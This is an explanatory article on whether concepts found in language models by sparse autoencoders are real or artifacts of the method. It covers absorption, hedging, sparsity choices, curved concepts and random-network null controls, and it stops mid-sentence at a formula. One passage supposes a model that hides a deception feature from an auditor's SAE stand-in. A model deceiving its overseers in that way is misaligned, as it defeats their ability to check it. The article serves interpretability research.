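# How to tell a new concept inside a model from an artifact of the decomposition method

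## What is claimed when a new concept is reported

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each of its layers, it produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The list is often several thousand numbers long. Training sets the weights that produce these numbers, but nobody assigns the numbers a meaning. Interpretability research tries to work out what they mean.

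Researchers often use a decomposition method, a procedure that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a set of parts, and then interpret the parts as concepts. For example, one part is strong wherever the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and another wherever the text is in Arabic script. Occasionally a part matches nothing that anyone had thought to look for. Such a part is a candidate feature, which means that someone has proposed it as a concept of the model but nobody has tested it yet. It may be real, or it may be an artifact, whose existence or apparent meaning comes from the method, the data or the way somebody selected it, and not from anything the model learned.

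### Directions and superposition

The simplest parts to try are single neurons, each of which contributes one number to the list. They make poor units because one neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small one-layer model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

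Researchers therefore look for directions. An activation of $n$ numbers is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to such a direction. Under this hypothesis, the concept is more strongly present the further an activation reaches along the direction, and adding more of the direction shifts the model's output to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and lists counterexamples, including features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

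An $n$-dimensional space can have at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. If each input involves only a handful of concepts, a model could give each concept its own nearly perpendicular direction with only a little interference. The superposition hypothesis is that models do this, so activations carry many more features than they have dimensions. The neuron that is active on both citations and Korean would then be one that several directions share.

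Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and neurons that respond to several features do not prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a small calculation in which such a neuron arises for another reason. A model has one neuron, either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron comes on for only one feature, the model's average loss is about 0.8. If it comes on for two, the loss falls to about 0.7, so training favours the mixed neuron even without superposition. Barez and colleagues add that decomposition methods can return readable parts even where superposition is absent, so finding such parts does not confirm the hypothesis.

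### The sparse autoencoder

If activations really are sums of a few directions from a large stock, one can try to recover the stock from the activations alone. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active parts out of a large set. The whole set is its dictionary. One part is a latent, which has a rule for when it is active and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction. For an activation $x$, the SAE computes

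$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + c_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Here $m$ is the number of latents, usually several times larger than $n$. The weights $w_i$ and the offset $c_i$ make up latent $i$'s rule. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the latent is inactive unless the weighted sum $w_i \cdot x$ is large enough, and $f_i(x)$ is its strength when it is active. The direction $d_i$ has length one, $b$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these to make the following loss small on average over many activations:

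$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x) .$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the active latents' strengths weighted by a positive number $\lambda$. Without this penalty, the SAE has so many latents that it could copy the activation without breaking it into informative parts. Fixing the length of $d_i$ prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by shrinking every strength and stretching every direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest latents for each input.

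The method works on large models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model of that year. In each SAE, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the explained variance was at least 65%. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces. It equals one minus a ratio, the average squared error divided by the average squared distance of activations from their mean. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

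The SAE's loss doesn't measure meaning or what later layers do with the activation. Bricken and colleagues point out that because the SAE isn't trained on a latent's effects on the model's output, those effects can serve as an independent check.

### How a latent gets a description

A trained latent is identified only by a number. Because there can be millions of latents, researchers use another language model to name them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run 10 million tokens of text through the model being studied and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they show an "explainer" model 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short description. At their prices, a million descriptions cost about $200.

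A second model, the scorer, then receives the description and some fresh text and predicts where the latent is active. The auto-interpretation score measures how good these predictions are. In simulation, the oldest version, the scorer predicts the latent's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection, it predicts only whether a whole excerpt activates the latent. In fuzzing, it receives excerpts with some tokens marked and predicts whether the latent is active on those tokens. A description that identifies the right token but the wrong context can score well on fuzzing and noticeably worse on detection.

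The score depends a good deal on which sequences are in the test set. For each latent, the benchmark *SAEBench* (2025) uses ten random sequences, two from the latent's strongest activations, and two drawn with a probability that rises with activation strength. If none of the ten random sequences activates the latent, a scorer that always answers "inactive" is right on ten of fourteen, or 71%. The excerpts given to the explainer also matter. Paulo and colleagues found that using only the strongest examples often yields clear descriptions that fail on the latent's weaker activations, while sampling evenly across all strengths can yield descriptions too broad to be informative.

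Even a perfect score shows only that the words predict the latent, not that the latent is part of the model in any interesting sense.

### One set of points, two sets of parts

Suppose each of a model's activations is a pair of numbers, and the three activations in a data set are (4, 3), (3, 4) and (7, 7). Two dictionaries each contain two directions of length one, and the offset $b$ is zero. The entries below are the strengths of each dictionary's directions that reconstruct the activations.

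| Activation | Set A: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Set B: (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 4 and 3 | 5 and 0 |
| (3, 4) | 3 and 4 | 0 and 5 |
| (7, 7) | 7 and 7 | 5 and 5 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths | 28 | 20 |

Both sets rebuild every point exactly, so both explain 100% of the variance. Suppose the model's next layer uses the first number to determine whether to produce a capital letter and the second to determine whether to produce a closing bracket. The model then uses set A, but training favors set B, because its lower sum of strengths gives it a lower loss for any positive $\lambda$. A different model could have the same three activations and a next layer that uses the two amounts in set B. In that case, the SAE would have found the set the model uses. Because the activations are identical in both models, no analysis of activations alone can distinguish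 the two cases.

Sparsity does not always distinguish between two dictionaries that reconstruct the data equally well. For example, eight points spaced evenly around the unit circle, starting at (1, 0), can be rebuilt from either of two dictionaries. One has four directions (right, up, left, down) and the other has the four diagonals. Each rebuilds four of the points with one latent and the other four with two, and the total strengths are equal, so the dictionaries have the same reconstruction error and the same sparsity penalty.

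Real dictionaries show the same kind of ambiguity. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can cover these with six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time, which is sparser. In GPT-2, a small language model, they found latents that look like such combinations. When they trained a second SAE on the first one's directions, a latent for "Einstein" split into latents for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others.

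Fixing the directions does not always determine which latents are active on an input. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries, any encoder (the half of the SAE that computes the strengths) has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

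A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can explain most of the variance in a set of activations and still recover few of the directions that make them up. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and most rare. Three of the four SAE types they trained explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions.

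### Five claims in one sentence

"The model has a new concept" sounds like one assertion. It contains at least five, and any of them can fail while others hold.

1. The method did not produce the candidate feature. Set B above fails here in the model that reads the two numbers separately. The tests are null controls (the same analysis run where the thing sought is known to be absent), planted features (ones that the experimenter puts in, so that the right answer is known), retraining from a different random starting point, and a search for the same concept with unrelated methods.

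2. The model acquired it in training. Text has patterns of its own, and these survive a trip through a network that has learned nothing: when Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights at random, the SAE still returned latents for single tokens. A latent can be faithful to the activations and still reflect only the data. Comparison with an untrained copy, or with the model before the training in question, bears on this.

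3. The model uses it. Activations can carry information that no later layer reads. Here the test is an intervention, which changes an activation during a run to see how the output changes. Barez and colleagues ask for three results: removing the feature removes the behaviour, adding it alone produces the behaviour, and the effect matches the concept without dragging others along.

4. The description is right. The Golden Gate Bridge latent of Templeton and colleagues is strongest on the bridge itself and weaker on similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments. Someone who saw only the top examples would call it a bridge latent. Someone who saw only the weak ones might say "landmarks". Counterexamples decide between such readings: texts that fit one description and not the other.

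5. It is new. This can mean that a fine-tuned model (one that has had further training on a narrower set of data) has the concept and its predecessor did not, which calls for a comparison of the two models. It can also mean that people did not have the concept before, which calls for a study of people. Neither follows from the other. Nor does either follow from the fact that the latent surprised the person who found it.

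The fifth claim is easy to overstate. In the one-layer model, three latents were active on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. One covered mostly letters and another mostly digits, but the third had no obvious rule. Bricken and colleagues noticed that it was strongly active on a token that encodes six spaces in a row. When they decoded the top examples for all three latents, only the third latent's examples contained stretches of readable text. Nobody had gone looking for that distinction inside a language model, but programmers have long known that base64 can encode text, so people learned something about the model rather than a new concept.

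### What missing labels take away

The evidence is much stronger when the concept has a definition outside the model. For their Arabic-script latent, Bricken and colleagues could use the Unicode standard, which assigns Arabic characters to fixed blocks. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. They could also count the Arabic tokens the latent missed. It was inactive on some instances of the Arabic prefix for "the", and a neighbouring latent was active on exactly those instances. Over 40 million tokens, the latent's strength correlated with the Unicode-based measure at 0.74.

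None of these figures is available for an unknown concept. Without an independent list of cases where the concept is present, nobody can count the cases the latent missed. The closest substitute for labels is the latent's own activity, which is also the source of the description. Fresh text helps against overfitting, but it still only tests the description against the latent, without showing whether the latent matches the concept. Even for concepts as familiar as brain science, Templeton and colleagues report that they could measure how often the concept was present when the latent was active, but had more difficulty measuring how often the latent was active when the concept was present. Base64 was easier to check because decoding a string settles whether it contains text, but no such test would exist for a candidate feature representing some unfamiliar quality of an argument.

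This is awkward, because SAEs have the most to offer when the concept is unknown. *Position* (2025), a position paper defending SAEs, separates tasks in which the concept is an input, known beforehand, from tasks in which it is an output. Simpler methods often beat SAEs at the first kind, and the paper argues that this is no reason to give up on SAEs for the second. That seems right, but mistakes show up more quickly when the concept is known beforehand.

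Nelson and colleagues conclude that recovery of true concepts cannot be evaluated without access to those concepts, whereas anyone can measure whether two training runs agree. They regard agreement as necessary for recovery, but it is not sufficient, because two runs can agree on the same artifact.

### If the dictionary is only a useful description

Many researchers no longer expect a decomposition to list a model's true parts. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are fundamentally made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,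 describes his team's related shift from reverse-engineering whole models to work it can check on concrete tasks.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the opposite view a precise form. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed set, that the strengths of those directions are recoverable from the activation, and that the inputs include a rich enough variety of the possible combinations. It proves that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can rebuild the activations exactly with fewer active parts per input, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many. (The theorem does not cover the two-dimensional example, because it concerns sets with more directions than dimensions.) Whether real models satisfy the assumptions is an empirical question. In two text-embedding models,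 about 70% of the latents in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries. That is more stability than one would expect on the pragmatic view, but the other 30% or so lacked a match in at least one of the larger dictionaries. Even under this theory, two features that always occur together cannot be separated.

This dispute matters less than it may seem for judging a reported concept. The pragmatic view gives up uniqueness: Set A and Set B are both correct descriptions of the three points, and a researcher may pick whichever is handier. But "fine-tuning gave this model a new concept" is a claim about the model. Even a researcher who regards the dictionary as only a tool needs evidence that the model learned the concept, that it uses it, that the words fit and that the concept was not there before. The first of these claims takes a weaker form, which is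 that the description must look better on this model than it would on a random network. To show that the description is useful, the researcher must also name a task and compare the description with the simplest method that could have done the same job.

The pragmatic view also limits what a failed search can show. Barez and colleagues describe an auditor who searches a more readable stand-in for a model, such as an SAE, and finds no part that indicates deception. Because the stand-in can reproduce the model's behaviour by other means, the auditor has learned only that the stand-in lacks such a part, and the model may still have one.

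## How decomposition methods produce false or distorted features

The dictionary with the lowest SAE loss does not always list the model's concepts correctly. When it doesn't, training moves the latents away from the concepts. This happens in a few ways that researchers now understand fairly well, and most of them leave signs that an analyst can look for.

### Absorption

Some features imply others. The word "short" starts with S, so a feature for "short" (the child) occurs only together with a feature for "starts with S" (the parent). Suppose the parent and child directions are perpendicular unit vectors $p$ and $c$, and the activation on "short" is $p + c$. A dictionary with one latent per feature reconstructs this with both latents at strength 1, which adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. A single latent with direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same activation with strength $\sqrt{2}$,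 which adds only about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the merged latent because its penalty is lower.

The dictionary still needs a latent along $p$ for all the other words that start with S. That latent must be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain $p$ twice. Encoder weights of $p - c$ do this, giving 1 on $p$ alone and 0 on $p + c$. The child never occurs without the parent, so the merged latent improves sparsity without adding reconstruction error. If $c$ did occur alone, the merged latent's closest reconstruction of it would have a squared error of 0.5.

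Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect in *A is for Absorption* and proved that it lowers the loss. (In their proof the penalty falls from 2 to 1, because they let the merged direction keep its full length.) They also trained a small SAE on synthetic activations with four features, and it recovered all four when the features occurred independently. When they made one feature occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent and left the other two features intact.

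The main example comes from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One latent looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is best). It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word. A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a supervised classifier, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it is about five times as strong on this token, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off hurt the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. That effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

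The study found absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found it more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. Absorption can also be partial. In a synthetic run where the child feature occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent still fired alongside the child, but its activation fell from 1 to 0.67.

One sign is that a general latent fails to activate on a few specific inputs while a narrow latent activates on exactly those. The Arabic-script latent that missed some instances of the prefix for "the" fits this pattern. A second sign is that the general latent's encoder contains a negative component of the narrow feature but its decoder direction does not. Chanin and colleagues caution that this mismatch may have other causes.

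When a concept is unfamiliar, an analyst has no reason to think that the exceptions are mistakes. The analyst may include them in the description, which then makes the concept seem stranger and more novel than anything the model has learned.

### Splitting and composition

Larger dictionaries often split a general latent into specific ones. In one Gemma dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for words starting with L, one for lower case and one for capitals. This split is harmless as long as the analyst notices both latents. Splitting matters more if the model uses the general feature and the dictionary no longer has a latent for it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary with separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, where "punctuation" is represented only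 by a component that their directions share.

The L1 penalty favours composition, as in the "blue square" latent, for the same reason it favours absorption. The penalty is 2 when blue and square have separate latents and 1.41 when they share one, even if the model treats colour and shape as independent.

Comparing dictionaries of different sizes reveals both effects. Leask and colleagues move latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, which they call stitching. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that worsens it duplicates something the dictionary already represents. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sort latents into these two groups by cosine similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary, with a cutoff of 0.7 for GPT-2. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close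 counterpart in a dictionary half the size, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Some of the remaining latents closely matched several latents in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they combine those latents.

Another check is to decompose the first dictionary's directions with a meta-SAE, the second SAE that split the "Einstein" latent. It has 2,304 latents for the dictionary's 49,152 directions and uses about four per direction. One part of "Einstein" was for words starting with a capital E, which is what absorption would leave behind. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked that latent's own description out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and because it is an SAE, it is open to the same distortions, so its parts may also be artifacts. For instance,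 it split the latent for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

### Hedging

A dictionary with too few latents fails differently, by mixing features in one latent. Suppose an SAE has a single latent and the data has two perpendicular features of length one, $f_1$ and $f_2$. On 30% of inputs $f_1$ occurs alone, on 10% both occur, and on the rest neither does. If the latent points exactly along $f_1$, it misses $f_2$ on a tenth of the inputs, for an average squared error of 0.10. If it points along roughly $0.96 f_1 + 0.29 f_2$, the average error falls to 0.07. The tilted latent adds an error of 0.08 when $f_1$ occurs alone, but reduces the error from 1 to 0.45 when both features occur. Because squared error weights one large miss more heavily than several small ones, training favors the mixture.

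*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes this effect and shows that correlation between features is enough to cause it, even without a hierarchy. If $f_2$ tends to occur without $f_1$, the latent picks up a negative component of $f_2$. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent the mixing when the features are weakly and positively correlated. It doesn't help with hierarchies or negative correlations, because mixing in those cases doesn't make the latent active more often.

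Hedging changes the encoder and decoder alike, so it doesn't produce the mismatch between them that reveals absorption. It can be tested for by adding latents. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, a new latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training, while also continuing to train the originals for comparison. They then measured how much the old latents' directions had changed along the new ones, and subtracted the change along random directions. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it persisted at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one run they added a single latent, which came to respond to style sheet links in web pages. The old latent with the largest loss along the new direction responded to "rel", the HTML attribute used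 in such links.

The two problems pull against each other. A wider dictionary reduces hedging and increases absorption.

### The wrong sparsity level

Anyone training an SAE must choose L0, the average number of latents active per input. Researchers have usually treated this choice as a matter of taste, a tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that there are right and wrong values.

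Researchers built synthetic activations from five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were present on average. The fifth feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2, meaning that two latents were active on average, learned all five features correctly. The researchers then started a second SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the first four features each acquired a component of the fifth. When the researchers reversed the correlation, that component became negative. They suggest that, in the same way, a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of a Harry Potter feature because the two rarely occur together.

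A larger version had 50 features, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary made of the 50 true directions had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error, which is how most papers compare SAEs, would therefore mean rejecting the correct one. Too low an L0 caused mixing in every latent, while too high an L0 also caused mixing but left many latents correct. Starting with a high L0 and lowering it during training fully repaired the damage, but starting low and raising it did not.

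A sign of the problem is that latents resemble one another more than they should, because many contain pieces of the same features. The paper measures this as the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latent directions. In the synthetic data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and the latents also worked best as classifiers on labelled tasks at an L0 of about 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

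The measure needs no labels, so it is useful when nobody knows the concepts in advance. It is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range. There may also be no single best L0, since at an L0 of 750 some Gemma latents appeared to be active too often and others too rarely.

### Concepts that fill a plane or a curve

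Some concepts seem to need more than one direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activations for days of the week, years, temperatures and colours, and found that they lie along curves and surfaces, with similar values close together. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so later layers respond to positions between the two averages.

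An SAE has no unique way to divide a shape such as a circle into latents. Two different dictionaries reconstructed eight points on a circle equally well. If the points fill the circle evenly, infinitely many dictionaries do equally well, because rotating a dictionary by any angle leaves the average error and average penalty unchanged. The boundaries between latents are therefore artifacts of the decomposition, even though the circle itself is in the model.

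Bhalla and colleagues distinguish ways a dictionary can cover a curve. A small fixed group of latents can span the whole space that contains the curve, with all of them active at every point, or each latent can cover its own stretch. The SAEs they trained on Llama fell in between, using more latents than the shape required, with overlapping and partly redundant ranges. To represent calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that activated every ten years, tracking the last digit, and others that tracked the decade. Someone who saw only one of the last-digit latents might report a concept of "years ending in 7", when the latent is just one part of how the dictionary represents years.

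Latents that represent the same curve can be identified by how often they are active together. For every pair of latents, the method estimates a coupling, which measures how strongly one latent's activity predicts the other's after accounting for how common each is and for all the other latents. Couplings are strongly negative between latents that tile the same curve, because they exclude one another, and positive between latents that jointly span it. In a small test on three known concepts, with three latents per concept, couplings picked out the right groups and the cosine similarity of the latents' directions did not. The method also found a group that nobody had been looking for, related to measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. This group is a hypothesis and needs the same tests as any single latent.

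### Waves that are not in the data

These problems are older than SAEs. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. PCA tends to return wave-shaped components even when the data's only structure is smoothness.

An example with four sensors in a ring shows why. Four independent random numbers lie between adjacent sensors, and each sensor reads the sum of the two nearest to it. Adjacent sensors share one number, so their readings have a correlation of 0.5. Opposite sensors share none, so their readings are uncorrelated. Nothing in this setup oscillates, yet PCA finds wave patterns. In the first component, which has half the variance, all four sensors move together. The next two have a quarter each and form a pair such as (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), which are one cycle of a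 cosine and one cycle of a sine. The fastest pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has no variance.

Neuroscientists encounter this problem when they analyze recordings of brain activity. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Shinn's demonstration that smooth signals, or time-shifted copies of one signal, produce oscillating components. Time shifts have this effect because $z(t + \tau)$ is approximately $z(t) + \tau z'(t)$ when $\tau$ is small. If many neurons carry the same bell-shaped signal $z$ with slightly different delays, PCA returns the bell and then a component close to its slope, which rises and falls like a wave. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* uses this argument to explain some of its own components as artifacts.

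Each component of such phantom oscillations has its own frequency, and the slower ones explain more variance, as *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) notes in a study of a network trained on nuclear physics. The leading components in that study separated nuclei with an even number of protons from those with an odd number. Smoothness alone would rank such a rapid alternation last, so this is reasonable evidence that the separation reflects something the network learned.

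The same caution applies to the curves in Llama. A curved PCA plot of temperatures shows little more than that neighbouring temperatures have similar activations. The smooth change in output between "Wednesday" and "Thursday" is better evidence, because PCA doesn't affect how the model responds.

### Real structure behind a distorted latent

Discarding every latent that shows one of these signs would be a mistake. The "short" latent responds to a real word and carries spelling information that the model uses. A hedged latent still points mostly at one feature, at least in simple cases. Bhalla and colleagues argue that many of the reported problems with SAEs, including dictionaries that change from one training run to the next, are to be expected if concepts lie on curves that can be divided in many equally good ways.

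Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points. Some latents almost never reappeared in other runs, but as a group they pointed into a subspace of the activations that did recur. This is a loose constraint, since by the paper's measure the subspace takes up about 60% of the dimensions. Removing these latents also had little effect on the model's predictions. So an unstable latent may well reflect something real, but that does little to support any particular description of it.

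### Which repairs help with which distortion

The best-known repair is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues designed against absorption and splitting. It trains several dictionaries nested inside one another. The first few latents must rebuild the activation on their own, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. Leaving aside the sparsity terms, the loss is

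$$\sum_{m} \beta_m \, \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents and $\beta_m$ is the weight of that level. In the original version every weight is 1.

In the "short" example, suppose the innermost dictionary has a latent for $p$ and none for "short". The squared error at that level is 2 if the $p$ latent is off and 1 if it is on, so switching it off now increases the error. On synthetic data with parent and child features, an ordinary SAE absorbed the parents, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions almost exactly. In Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse.

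However, the inner dictionaries of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow, which causes hedging. The *Feature Hedging* paper shows that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging, and proposes giving the inner levels smaller weights. Absorption adds a negative component of the child feature to the parent's encoder, and hedging adds a positive one, so the right weight can make the two roughly cancel. With one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 gave a nearly perfect dictionary. In Gemma, SAEs that gave each level 0.75 times the weight of the next larger level outperformed both ordinary SAEs and the original Matryoshka SAEs on several benchmarks, but not all. Chanin and colleagues do not expect one set of weights to suit every feature.

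*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels. The remedy for a badly chosen L0 is to train at several values and compare the results. SAEs that learn a separate threshold for each latent need less careful tuning. In the synthetic data, they settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalties. Crosscoders, which fit one dictionary to two models, have further faults, shrinkage and decoupling, that can make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

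There is no comparable fix for concepts that lie on curves. Bhalla and colleagues trained several types of SAE, including Matryoshka SAEs, and averaged over all types, the dictionaries still spread each curve over too many latents. The best option they know of is to group the latents afterwards by their couplings, but they call this a workaround because the groups can be no cleaner than the latents in them.

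## Running the same analysis where there is nothing to find

Checking a latent for absorption, hedging and the other distortions doesn't show how often the same method would return an equally convincing latent from a model that had learned nothing. To find out, an analyst can run a null control, which means removing the thing the claim is about, repeating every other step unchanged, and comparing the two results.

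In a well-known example from neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues (2009) placed a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found that the signal in parts of the salmon's brain predicted the emotional content. The analysis had tested many small volumes of tissue without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared predictive by chance.

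*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes similar cases in interpretability. An early one involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a network's output. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues randomised networks' weights and found that the maps could still look plausible. A map that looks much the same before and after randomisation can't be showing what the network learned. Researchers have since found the same problem in several other methods, including SAEs.

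### Choosing what to take away

There is more than one way to arrange for nothing to be there, and each tests a different claim.

| What the analyst does | What stays the same | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces all of the model's weights with random ones | The text and the architecture | Training gave the model this feature |
| Replaces all weights except the embeddings (the learned vectors for each token) | The text, the architecture and the embeddings | The layers after the embeddings learned this feature |
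| Feeds the trained model a fresh random vector for every token | The trained weights | The score can tell a pattern from noise |
| Holds part of the dictionary at its random starting values | The trained model and its activations | Learning that part of the dictionary mattered |
| Shuffles labels among the texts | The model, the dictionary and the texts | The latent goes with the label |

A latent can pass one of these controls and fail another. SAEs trained on random networks often have latents for single words, so a latent for the word "papers" is no evidence that the model learned anything in training. A random dictionary may still lack such a latent.

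The control should differ from the real analysis in only one respect. A network with its original starting weights doesn't meet this standard, because training changes the size of the weights as well as their arrangement, and some of the difference in results may come from size. Shuffling the trained weights, or drawing new ones with the same mean and variance, avoids the problem.

The control should repeat any search that led to the finding. Someone who read through 10,000 latents and reported the strangest one should also read through 10,000 latents from the random model and compare the strangest latent from each.

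### Readable latents in untrained models

The broadest test of SAEs against random weights is by Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers also published the weights from before training. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and each came in five versions:

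- the trained model
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, matching the mean and variance of each original weight matrix
- the same, but with the original embeddings and output weights
- the model as it was before any training
- a noise control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding, so that no token looked the same twice

They trained SAEs on several layers of each version, with 64 latents per activation dimension and 32 active latents per token. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described each latent and then did the fuzzing test on marked tokens. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the scorer ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1.

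In the largest model, the curves for the trained version and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. On explained variance and the other usual measures, the randomised versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control. The result held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text, and when they varied the dictionary size. The auto-interpretation score was also insensitive to poor dictionaries. In the one-billion-parameter model, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active per token were clearly worse at reconstruction, but their latents scored about as well as those of the other SAEs.

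One latent in the paper, from layer 20 of a fully randomised model, shows how this can mislead a reader. The automatic explainer was given examples and asked for a concept, and it described the latent as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". That sounds like an unusual, abstract concept of ownership or power, but in the top examples the latent is active only on the token "Stark", in the names Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

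Random networks can have such latents because they don't destroy the structure of their input. Suppose each token's vector is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is a long list of strengths, most of them zero. A layer that multiplies by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the strengths $z$ are the same, and so just as sparse. An SAE that could find the parts of $x$ therefore has a good chance of finding the parts of $Wx$. This argument leaves out the non-linear steps in real networks. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random two-layer networks produced fairly sparse outputs even from pure noise, so random weights may also add sparse structure. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

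So a readable latent in a random network may be an SAE error, but it can also correctly describe something in the text that reached the activations without any learning. Even then, it would be wrong to claim that the model acquired the concept in training.

### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the versions. For each latent, they took its top examples and worked out how its total activation was divided among different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$, the token entropy is

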